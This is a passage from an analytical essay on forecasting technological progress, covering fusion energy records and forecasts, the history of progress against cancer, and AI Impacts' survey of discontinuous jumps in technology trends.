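Multiplying both sides by T gives the *triple product*, density × temperature × confinement time. For deuterium and tritium, the lowest value that allows ignition is 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, at a temperature of 14 keV. Real plasmas need somewhat more, because they contain impurities and are cooler at the edges.

*Energy gain* is the fusion energy a plasma releases divided by the energy supplied to it. A gain of 1 requires about a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition.

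### The records from 1957 to 1995

Wurzel and Hsu's *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) updates their compilation of published results. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Increase still needed for ignition | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million-fold | – |
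| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120-fold | 0.9 years |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24-fold | 2.6 years |
| JET, a European machine in Britain | 1991 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.8-fold | 3 years |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7-fold | 9 years |

ZETA squeezed its plasma with the magnetic field of a current running through the plasma. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which external coils add a strong field around the ring. Its plasma held its heat for 3 thousandths of a second, about 30 times as long as ZETA's. All the later machines in the table are tokamaks.

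From T-3 to TFTR the triple product doubled every 1.7 years on average, but about ten of the fifteen doublings came in the first nine years. Someone extrapolating the average growth since T-3 would have predicted in 1978 that a tokamak would reach ignition conditions in 1984. Repeating the extrapolation in 1984 would have given a date of about 1990, and repeating it in 1995 would have given 1998. No tokamak has reached those conditions yet.

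Growth in the triple product slowed because each step needed a larger machine. Heat takes longer to escape from a large plasma, so researchers who had already reached fusion temperatures could gain most by building bigger. JET and TFTR started up in the early 1980s and took about a decade to set their records. The next large step is ITER, the international reactor in France, whose vessel has an interior volume of 1,400 cubic meters, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu project that in 2039 ITER will reach a triple product about nine times TFTR's, with half the temperature, one and a half times the density and 13 times the confinement time. If ITER meets that date, the triple product will have doubled only once every 14 years since 1995.

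The triple product also made some machines look closer to ignition than they were. A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but nothing can make up for a temperature that is too low. Alcator C reached 4% of the ignition value at 1.5 keV, a temperature at which no plasma can ignite. TFTR set its triple-product record at 43 keV, which is hotter than ideal, with a gain of only 0.16. Nine months earlier, it had reached a gain of 0.28 with a lower triple product. JET has held the tokamak record for gain since 1997, when it reached 0.63 without setting a triple-product record.

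The record has been flat since 1995, but researchers didn't spend all 30 years trying to beat it. JET's last campaigns with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, tested long pulses in preparation for ITER. One pulse released 69 megajoules, the most fusion energy a tokamak had produced in one experiment, at a gain of 0.37. A forecaster who counted all 30 years as failed attempts at a higher gain would be too pessimistic.

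### Four goals that people call fusion power

Forecasts of "fusion power" may refer to any of four goals. *Scientific gain* compares the fusion energy with the energy that reaches the plasma or target. *Wall-plug gain* compares the fusion energy with the electricity the whole plant draws. A plant produces *net electricity* if it generates more than it consumes, and *competitive electricity* if it can also sell the surplus at a price buyers will pay.

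Wurzel and Hsu connect scientific gain, Q, to net electricity:

**Surplus electricity / electricity consumed = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1**

Here a is the share of the plant's heat that it turns into electricity, typically 0.4, and b is the share of the electricity it consumes that reaches the plasma or target as heating. They use b = 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers. The formula has Q + 1 because the heating energy also comes out as heat. Setting the surplus to zero gives the third row below.

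| Goal | Q needed, magnetic machine | Q needed, laser machine | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific gain of 1 | 1 | 1 | By lasers, in 2022 |
| Whole-plant gain of 1 | 1.4 | 10 | No |
| Net electricity | 2.6 | 24 | No |
| Competitive electricity | About 20, if costs are low enough | About 100, if costs are low enough | No |

The most advanced tokamak result, 0.63, is therefore within a factor of about four of net electricity, but a factor of 30 short of a practical plant. Wurzel and Hsu call a whole-plant gain of 1 fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew under power. Like their 1903 airplane, a machine that only just reached this gain would have little practical use.

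Announcements of fusion results often use the most flattering definition of energy gain. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser installation in California, produced 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy. Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* reported the laboratory's announcement that this was more energy than the fuel had absorbed. By that measure, the gain was about five. The lasers had delivered 1.9 megajoules to the target, so the scientific gain, the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy delivered, was about 0.7.

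### How far the laser results go

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) produced about 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This gain of 1.5 was the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. The record gain has since risen to 4.13.

Much of the energy never reaches the target as light. The lasers first produce about 4 megajoules of infrared light, and the facility loses half of that in converting it to ultraviolet, according to *The Future of Ignition* (2025), a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF. Press reports of the 2022 experiment put the electricity the lasers drew at about 300 megajoules. On that figure, the whole-plant gain was about 0.01 in 2022 and 0.03 for the 2025 record. With the 10% laser efficiency that Wurzel and Hsu assume, the 2025 gain would have been about 0.4, less than half of what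 a Kitty Hawk moment requires.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that it plans to raise NIF's laser energy to 2.6 megajoules, which could allow yields above 30 megajoules. That would be a scientific gain of about 12, half of what a laser machine needs to produce net electricity. But NIF's main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. Its designers had no reason to minimize its electricity use, so its low efficiency is weak evidence about the efficiency of a laser plant designed to sell power.

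NIF's results also show how a sudden jump can follow gradual improvements. The August 2021 yield was 25 times the 2018 record and eight times the best result from earlier that year, according to LLNL (2022). The team's final changes were small: they made the fuel capsule slightly smaller and narrowed the holes through which the laser beams enter its metal container from 3.64 to 3.1 millimeters. Once the fuel is hot enough, the helium nuclei produced by fusion heat the fuel around them, which then produces more of them, so a slightly better target can yield far more energy.

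The triple product did not reflect this jump. In Wurzel and Hsu's tables, it is slightly lower for the August 2021 experiment than for a 2017 experiment that released about 4% as much energy. Ignited fuel flies apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. Temperature was a more useful measure near the threshold, and it rose from 4.5 to 10.9 keV between the two experiments.

### Forecasts and what became of them

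In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1975 the best published tokamak result was less than 1/2,000 of the value needed for ignition. His prediction came true in 2022 if a scientific gain above 1 is enough to fulfill it, but it hasn't come true yet if he meant power stations.

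In the early 1960s, John Nuckolls, a physicist at Livermore, estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser light would be enough to ignite a target. Ignition took about two million joules, as Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional model, in which a capsule collapses perfectly evenly.

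The laboratory discovered the error by building larger lasers. Its Janus laser delivered 10 joules in 1974. In 1977 Shiva delivered 10,200, ten times what Nuckolls had estimated ignition would require, but the fuel did not ignite. Shiva's infrared light produced fast electrons that heated the fuel too early and spoiled the compression. Nova followed in the 1980s with 40,000 joules of ultraviolet light, and then NIF with 1.8 million. The laboratory expected NIF to achieve ignition by 2012, but it took until 2022.

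An effort-based prior would have been wiser than Nuckolls's single estimate of 1,000 joules. Suppose a forecaster had treated that estimate as a minimum and given each doubling of laser energy beyond it a 10% chance of achieving ignition. The forecaster would have seen about a 31% chance that ignition would need two million joules or more. Ignition actually took eleven doublings, which would not have been especially surprising under this rule.

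The American magnetic fusion plan of 1976 tied its dates to funding. Four of its five funding paths led to a demonstration plant, in 1990, 1993, 1998 or 2005. Congress provided $225 million for 1997, worth about $90 million in 1978 dollars, which was an eighth of the yearly average needed for the 1998 date. At that rate, the $15 billion required for that path would have taken more than 160 years to spend. The budget was higher in the early 1980s, but it never came near that average.

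### Would the money have been enough?

The planners' dates failed mainly because nobody paid for the work they depended on. The history of the triple product supports this explanation. It rose quickly while governments were paying for new machines, and stopped rising when no government built a successor to JET and TFTR. The American program closed TFTR in 1997, soon after dropping its target date for a demonstration plant.

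The plan might still have failed, even if governments had paid for it. In 1976 the best tokamak fell short of the ignition value by a factor of about 900, and the planners were estimating the cost of machines far beyond anyone's experience. Governments did later pay for a very large machine, ITER, which has the support of the European Union, the United States, China and four other countries. Its managers have repeatedly postponed its start, partly because they had to repair defective vessel sections and cracked cooling pipes.

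Reaching ignition would also have left other problems unsolved. Neutrons carry four-fifths of the fusion energy, and over time they weaken the materials around the plasma and make them radioactive. No fusion machine has exposed its walls to as many neutrons as a power plant would over years of operation.

Tritium is another difficulty, because it decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat all year would burn about 56 kilograms, more than the world's civilian stock. The plant would therefore have to make its own by letting neutrons strike lithium. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some of those neutrons will escape or hit something else. Designers plan to make up for the losses by adding materials that release extra neutrons, but nobody has run a complete system that breeds as much tritium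 as it burns.

More money could have paid for tests of materials and tritium breeding decades ago, so low funding partly explains these problems too. But a larger research budget cannot guarantee that a complicated plant will sell electricity more cheaply than its competitors, and Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and social acceptance as being as important as energy gain. Lack of money is therefore a good explanation for why there was no demonstration plant in 1998, but a weaker one for why there is no competitive fusion power.

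The triple product does not measure any of this, so a forecaster could have tracked it perfectly and still known little about how much work remained after ignition.

### Magnets, ITER and the private machines in late 2026

ITER is currently doing better than its history would suggest. Workers installed the seventh of the nine modules that form the tokamak's core on November 25–26, 2026, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). They had installed the sixth almost six months ahead of the schedule set in 2024. Operation is still due to start in 2034, and ITER will not generate electricity even if it reaches its intended gain of 10.

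Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is trying to get a similar result from a much smaller tokamak called SPARC. The pressure a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of its strength, and at a given temperature the fusion power per cubic meter grows with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore increase the power per cubic meter sixteenfold. Conventional superconductors stop working in very strong fields, but high-temperature superconductors, discovered in the 1980s, can withstand them. SPARC's magnets use these superconductors and are designed to reach 12.2 tesla.

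SPARC's projected triple product is about 6 × 10²¹, close to ITER's. SPARC's plasma would hold heat for only a fifth as long as ITER's but would be four times as dense.

These magnets are a good candidate for an enabling tool. The company's chief science officer told Shankland that physicists who reviewed SPARC's early design expected it to exceed a gain of 1 and doubted only that the company could build the magnets. That is a company's account of its own critics, but later tests support the claim that it could build them. A large prototype worked in 2021, and by August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the production magnets that surround the plasma. Other people discovered the materials, but fusion engineers had to turn them into large magnets, so part of this work counts as effort on fusion.

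Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in August 2026 that it would start operating SPARC "in coming months", first at low power and then in steps toward a gain above 1. It designed the machine for a gain above 10, which leaves some margin for error. But the schedule has slipped, and Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update lists SPARC's main result for 2027.

Investors are already funding work on the next step, a commercial plant. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company raised the money for this work in July 2026. *Less Than 10 Years?* (August, 2026) cites the old joke that fusion is always ten years away, and reports that the company has also applied to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s.

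Most private companies have chosen designs that have achieved much lower results so far, because they expect them to make cheaper power plants. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports that General Fusion, a Canadian company, announced in October 2026 that its machine had heated plasma past 1 keV, a temperature tokamaks reached in the 1970s. NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, announced that Pacific Fusion had broken ground in August on a research campus in New Mexico. Having several independent designs improves the chance that at least one will work, but all of them would have to solve the cost problem, and those that burn tritium would also have to breed it.

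The new magnets make it unclear how much past effort a forecaster should count. Suppose each doubling of the time spent on fusion has a 10% chance of producing a commercial power station. Counting from 1951 gives a 2% chance within the next ten years, while counting from the magnet test of 2021 gives 15%. Starting from 2021 is reasonable when forecasting a scientific gain above 1 in a tokamak, although SPARC's design calculations are better evidence than either count. It is much harder to justify for commercial power, because stronger magnets don't breed tritium, and a smaller machine with the same output sends more neutrons through each square meter of its walls.

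## Is the war on cancer a failure, or many separate problems counted as one?

The cancer death rate measures the outcome people care about, but it combines many diseases with different causes and treatments. Doctors learned to cure some of these diseases within a few years, while others still kill most of the people who get them, so the overall rate has changed slowly.

### What politicians promised

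In September 1970 Congress unanimously passed a resolution calling for a crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary (McKenzie, 1971, *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, Library of Congress). A panel advising the Senate then proposed an independent agency modeled on NASA, with a budget of $400 million in 1972, rising to $1 billion in 1976. The National Cancer Institute was receiving about $230 million a year at the time of the proposal.

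In January 1971, President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research. He wanted the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon", according to the National Cancer Institute's history page *National Cancer Act of 1971*. The act he signed that December left the work with the institute but had it submit its budget directly to the president.

Some of the program's founders were more careful. Benno Schmidt, who had chaired the Senate's panel, warned Nixon in 1973 that the public might expect too much. In his report, quoted in The Cancer Letter (2023), he said the program was not comparable to a moon shot, because it could not simply speed up the use of known basic science. Even *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, an undated lobbying memo that asked for victory by 1976, conceded that cancer "is really a group of diseases".

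The institute's later goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000 had two versions. The plan in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* (1985) was to cut the rate to half of what the institute projected for 2000, and it projected a rising rate because of lung cancer. A year later the institute's director, Vincent DeVita, measured the cut from the 1980 rate, which was a harder target.

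Both versions assumed steady progress. The 1985 planners expected the share of adults who smoked to fall from 34% to 15% and survival after treatment to improve by 1.5% a year, and they deliberately left out major breakthroughs. In DeVita's account for ACCC, halving smoking would lower the death rate by 15%, wider screening by 3%, and better treatment by 20–25%. Most of the rest would presumably have had to come from changes in diet.

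The cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and then fell by less than 1% a year for the rest of the decade, according to *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2000 it was still more than 90% of its peak.

### Bailar and Smith's case

John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa had already said in 1986 that the target was unrealistic. Their paper from that year, *Progress Against Cancer?*, compared several measures of cancer deaths between 1962 and 1982. The number of Americans who died of cancer each year rose by 56%, deaths per 100,000 people rose by 25%, and the age-adjusted death rate rose by 8.7%.

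Age adjustment removes the effect of an aging population. Statisticians find the death rate in each age group and then average these rates, using the age mix of one fixed population as the weights:

**Age-adjusted rate = sum over age groups of (share of the fixed population × death rate in that group)**

Suppose 80% of the fixed population is under 65, with 50 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, and the other 20% has 1,000 deaths per 100,000. The age-adjusted rate is 40 + 200 = 240 per 100,000. If the country gets older but the risk at each age stays the same, total deaths rise and the adjusted rate remains 240.

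Bailar and Smith distrusted counts of new cases because these depend on how hard doctors look for cancer. In 1974, reported breast cancers jumped after the wives of the president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease and a campaign promoted screening. Breast cancer deaths did not change correspondingly.

Bailar and Smith also insisted on counting all cancers together, so that nobody could pick the favorable ones. Colleagues had suggested leaving out lung cancer, which turns an 8% rise since 1950 into a 13% fall. But stomach and cervical cancer had declined for reasons largely unrelated to treatment. If those are left out as well, the rate barely changes, from 130.1 per 100,000 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. They called 35 years of work, most of it on treatment, a "qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

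DeVita and Stanford's David Korn replied that many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated in the early 1970s or before. Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement made by 1981 should have been visible in the 1983 figures.

Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, made the better objection that a single average hides opposite trends in different age groups. Between 1950 and 1980, the cancer death rate fell in every age group they compared under 50 and rose in every older one. It fell 31% at ages 30–34 and rose 21% at ages 65–69. They suspected that smoking and more accurate death certificates explained much of the rise among older people.

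Bailar and Smith pointed out that the 31% fall was about 8 deaths per 100,000 people, while the 21% rise was 125. That is a good reply about how many people die, but a weaker one about whether treatment was improving, because better treatment of the young is progress even when smoking is killing more old people.

Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, extended the figures to 1994, when the age-adjusted cancer death rate was 6.0% higher than in 1970 but 1.0% below its 1991 peak. The National Cancer Institute (1997) noted that it had earlier calculated a fall of 2.6%. The choice of fixed population used for age adjustment can affect such figures. Death rates were falling fastest among younger people, so using a younger population, such as that of 1940 or 1970, makes the trend look better.

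Bailar and Gornik expected the decline to continue, mainly because people had been giving up smoking. They doubted that marvelous new treatments were waiting to be found. They were right about the decline but too pessimistic about treatment for several cancers.

### The figures in 2026

*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the 34% fall in the age-adjusted death rate between 1991 and 2023 prevented 4.8 million deaths, compared with what would have happened if death rates had stayed at their peak. About two-thirds of the people saved were men, whose death rate had peaked higher, largely because more of them smoked. Some of the prevented deaths therefore reflect a partial reversal of the earlier rise in cancer deaths caused by smoking.

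The decline averages 1.3% a year. At that pace, the rate will reach half its peak in about 2044.

Five-year survival has risen more impressively, from 49% of patients diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 70% of those diagnosed in 2015–2021. These figures compare patients with similar people in the general population to remove the effect of other causes of death. But five-year survival can rise in two ways without anyone living longer.

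Earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without prolonging anyone's life, an effect called *lead-time bias*. Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer at 67, when symptoms appear, and dies of it at 70, three years after diagnosis. If a scan had found the tumor at 64 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but he would count as a five-year survivor.

Survival rates can also rise because of *overdiagnosis*, the discovery of tumors that would never have caused harm. If 50 of 100 patients with dangerous tumors live for five years, survival is 50%. If screening then finds 100 harmless tumors, 150 of 200 patients live for five years, so survival is 75%, although the same 50 people die. Something like this probably happened with prostate cancer. Bailar and Gornik report that the rate of new diagnoses doubled between 1974 and 1990 without visibly affecting deaths.

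A change in the mix of tumors can have a similar effect. Five-year survival for pancreatic cancer rose from 4% in the mid-1990s to 13%. Over the same period, a less aggressive type, which doctors often find by accident, grew from 4% to 10% of cases. Its survival rate is 72%, compared with 8% for the common type. That shift adds about four percentage points to the overall survival rate, nearly half of the apparent gain.

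### Smoking, screening and treatment

How much each cause contributed varies by cancer. For lung cancer, the timing points to smoking. Women took up cigarettes later than men and were slower to quit, and their lung cancer death rate peaked in 2002, twelve years after men's. It has since fallen by 38%, compared with 62% for men.

Comparing new cases with deaths roughly separates the effect of prevention from the effects of earlier detection and better treatment. Over the past decade, men's lung cancer death rate fell by 4.7% a year, while new cases fell by 3% a year. Fewer cases explain about two-thirds of the decline in men's deaths, and earlier detection and better treatment explain the rest. Women's death rate fell by 3.5% a year and new cases by 1.3%, so fewer cases explain only a little over a third of the decline. Screening has probably played a limited part, since only 18% of eligible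 people had a lung scan in 2022.

Smoking matters much less for breast cancer. The breast cancer death rate has fallen 44% since 1989, which Siegel and colleagues estimate means 546,000 fewer deaths. They cite a study in which treatment accounted for three-quarters of this progress and earlier diagnosis through screening for the rest, which would be about 410,000 and 137,000 fewer deaths, respectively.

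Another study they cite, which covers cancer more broadly, estimates that better survival among patients at the same stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. Comparing patients at the same stage removes much of the distortion from earlier diagnosis, but not all, because screening can also find tumors earlier within a stage.

These results show that both sides of the 1986 argument were partly right. Prevention made a very large difference, as Bailar and Smith said it would. Treatment also did more than the national death rate could show at the time.

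### Fast successes in a slow total

Several cancers improved quickly once doctors had an effective drug:

| Cancer | What changed | Result | Share of US cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testicular | Cisplatin, a platinum-based drug | Five-year survival rose from 76% (1973–75) to 87% (1977–81) | 0.1% |
| Childhood cancers, including leukemia | Better treatment | Death rates fell by about half from the 1970s to the mid-1990s | 0.3% (1993) |
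| Chronic myeloid leukemia | Imatinib and similar drugs | Five-year survival rose from 22% (mid-1970s) to 70% (2015–21) | 0.2% |
| Melanoma that has spread | New drugs for advanced disease | Five-year survival rose from 16% (mid-1990s) to 35% (2015–21) | 1.4% (all melanoma) |
| Pancreatic | Nothing comparable | Five-year survival is still only 13% | 8.4% |

The shares are for 2026 unless the table gives another year. They are small partly because the treatments work, but most of these cancers were never common causes of death.

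Imatinib reached American patients in 2001, four years after Bailar and Gornik's article. It blocks an overactive protein that drives chronic myeloid leukemia, and most patients can now expect to live almost as long as other people. But the disease accounts for only about one in 500 cancer deaths.

Melanoma shows how sudden progress against one cancer can be hard to see in total cancer deaths. After two decades with little change, its death rate fell by almost 6% a year between 2013 and 2017. Because melanoma causes only 1.4% of cancer deaths, a 6% fall lowers the national total by less than 0.1%.

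Prevention can also depend on a single invention. Vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, became available in 2006. They prevent infection, often decades before a tumor would appear, so any effect on deaths comes slowly. If vaccination eventually prevented all cervical cancer deaths, projected at 4,200 in 2026, total cancer deaths would fall by 0.7%. The virus also causes throat and tongue cancers, whose death rates have risen by 2% a year since 2009.

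Efforts against pancreatic cancer have had no such success. Its death rate rose gradually from the mid-1990s and has only recently leveled off. The disease is projected to kill 52,740 Americans in 2026, about five times as many as testicular cancer, chronic myeloid leukemia and melanoma combined.

### How many jumps become a smooth curve

Cotton-Barratt argues that a field made up of many different problems should make roughly equal progress with each doubling of effort. He assumes that the problems' difficulties spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single problem matters far more than the others. Each tenfold range of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems, with similar total benefits. He finds roughly the same pattern whether people solve the easiest problems first, choose the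 best value for money or work on everything at once.

The last case is simple to work out. Suppose researchers put the same effort into each of N problems, and the log-uniform rule applies to each with the same limits. The chance that any one of them is solved, p, is then the fraction of the logarithmic range that effort has covered. The expected share of problems solved is also p, so it rises with the logarithm of effort. If the problems are independent, the share solved varies around that average with a standard deviation of:

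**√(p(1 − p)/N)**

At the halfway point, p is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.5/√N. For a single problem that is 50 percentage points, since the problem is either solved or not. For 25 problems it is 10 points, and for 200 it is about 3.5.

Suppose there are 200 problems and the hardest could take 10,000 times as much effort as the easiest. Each doubling of total effort then solves about 15 of them, give or take four. Nobody can predict which ones, so each solution may come as a surprise, but the number solved would rise steadily with the logarithm of effort. On a constant budget, each doubling takes longer than the last, so researchers solve fewer problems per year even if they are as capable as before.

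A smooth total therefore says little about whether the problems inside it yield gradually or suddenly.

### Are the problems really independent?

Cancers differ greatly in how many people they kill, which makes the total less smooth than the simple formula implies. If w is each problem's share of the whole, the standard deviation at the halfway point is 0.5 times the square root of the sum of w². If the cancers of each organ count as one problem, the deaths that Siegel and colleagues project for 2026 give a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, the same as for 13 problems of equal size. Lung cancer causes a fifth of all cancer deaths and accounts for about half of the sum of w². Dividing each organ's cancers into their many subtypes would lower the standard deviation.

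Shared causes and mechanisms push it back up. If every pair of problems has a correlation of r, the standard deviation is:

**√(p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r])**

If each of 200 problems has a 50% chance of having been solved, the standard deviation of the share solved is 3.5 percentage points when the problems are independent, but 16 points when the correlation between them is 0.1. Adding more problems barely reduces the 16 points, because their outcomes are correlated.

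Smoking is the clearest shared cause. It causes about 30% of American cancer deaths, across several organs, so a cheap and reliable way to stop people smoking would have made many death rates fall together. Instead, people quit gradually over decades, and the harm to those who had smoked took years to fade. Much of the steady decline since 1991 therefore comes from this one slow change rather than from many breakthroughs. The smooth curve fits Cotton-Barratt's argument but is not strong evidence for it.

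Many kinds of tumor avoid attack by switching off immune cells, so a drug that prevents this might have brought sudden progress against several cancers at once. Such drugs have helped some patients with advanced melanoma live much longer. For advanced liver cancer, newer immune drugs have improved survival only modestly, and the common type of pancreatic cancer remains almost as deadly as before. The national cancer death rate fell by 1.5% in 2023, close to its long-run average decline, so it shows no jump either. So far, progress against one cancer that evades the immune system has not reliably brought similar progress against others.

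Cotton-Barratt's assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated is also doubtful here. The lobbying memo noted that drugs worked against only four or five minor cancers and gave only temporary relief from the biggest killers. This is partly true by definition, since a common cancer that doctors could cure would no longer be a big killer. But because the early successes were against minor cancers, they lowered the death rate less than their number would suggest.

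Whether cancer is one problem or many matters most for the original promise to conquer it, because that requires solving all of the problems, while reducing the death rate requires solving only some. In the example of 200 independent problems, if effort has covered 99% of the range of difficulty, about 198 should be solved, but the chance that all 200 are is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. With a 10,000-fold range, getting from the halfway point to 99% would take about 90 times the effort already spent.

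## Across many technologies, how often does progress jump, and why?

The cancer death rate looks smooth partly because it combines many diseases. To find out how often a single technology jumps, researchers need separate records for many technologies. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected such records for 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps. In about a third of them, at least one event clearly put the trend more than a century ahead.

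### What AI Impacts counted

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress, usually assuming linear or exponential growth. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They also judged by eye whether the new value lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large, clear jumps and five that caused moderate, clear ones. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier records were too noisy, short or irregular for the jump to mean much. (She also gives the number of trends as 37.) These are the ten large ones:

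| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable |
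| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | A busy crossing and a new theory of design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | Nuclear fission |
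| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile needs extreme speed to go that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump, and 20 had a jump of some kind. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are too high for technology in general, and AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events also overlap, because they all concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

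On average, a trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years. That rate is hard to apply to a modern technology because some of the records cover thousands of years with very little data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. The share of progress that came from such jumps may be more useful. It was about 14% of the total progress in a trend, even in a collection that favors sudden cases.

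Famous inventions often caused no jump in progress. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Chess programs and particle accelerators improved smoothly. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

The choice of metric can create a jump or remove one. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, which was far quicker than a ship, but Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. When a jump is measured in years of progress at the previous rate, its size also depends on how slow that rate was. The telegraph's jump comes to 2,085 years partly because ships had been getting faster so gradually.

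### Why the jumps happened

In 1919, two British airmen flew about 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The jump was so large because aircraft had been getting faster for years without the range to cross the ocean. The Wrights' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to make the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

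Ballistic missiles had to cause a similar jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. It needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest point, while the fastest earlier aircraft in the record flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft.

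Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This jump had several causes. Physicists had recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no nuclear explosion. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on building one.

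Nobody could have predicted this jump from the history of TNT, but a physicist could have calculated how much energy fission would release by comparing the mass of a uranium nucleus with the masses of its fragments. The jump also depends on the metric. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were cheaper than conventional explosives for the same blast. Because the budget was huge, the jump was also smaller relative to effort than relative to time.

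Progress in superconductors jumped after a discovery showed that the accepted temperature limit was wrong. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The first, discovered in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later YBa₂Cu₃O₇ worked above 90 kelvin. The record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, up from 0.41 kelvin a year before.

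In this case the jump started a period of faster progress, as jumps often did in other trends. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Practical use took much longer. The new fusion magnets use high-temperature superconductors, but the first large prototype magnet for SPARC did not work until 2021, 34 years after the discovery.

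Whether the *Great Eastern* was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was expected to grow linearly or exponentially. A hyperbola fitted to the size of British warships cuts that lead to little more than a decade. But the hyperbola rises to infinity in the late 1860s, so no ship could have been much further ahead of it, and the short lead is weaker evidence against a jump than it seems. The curve was also a poor guide to later ships, since by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

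The ship also lost money for years, and its owners never filled its holds. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had the means to build a giant ship and thought it a good idea. Similarly, the Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried only a small payload. Engineers might have been able to build one much earlier if anyone had wanted it.

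### What usually comes before and after a breakthrough

A colleague of Grace's looked for regularities in the same material. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four:

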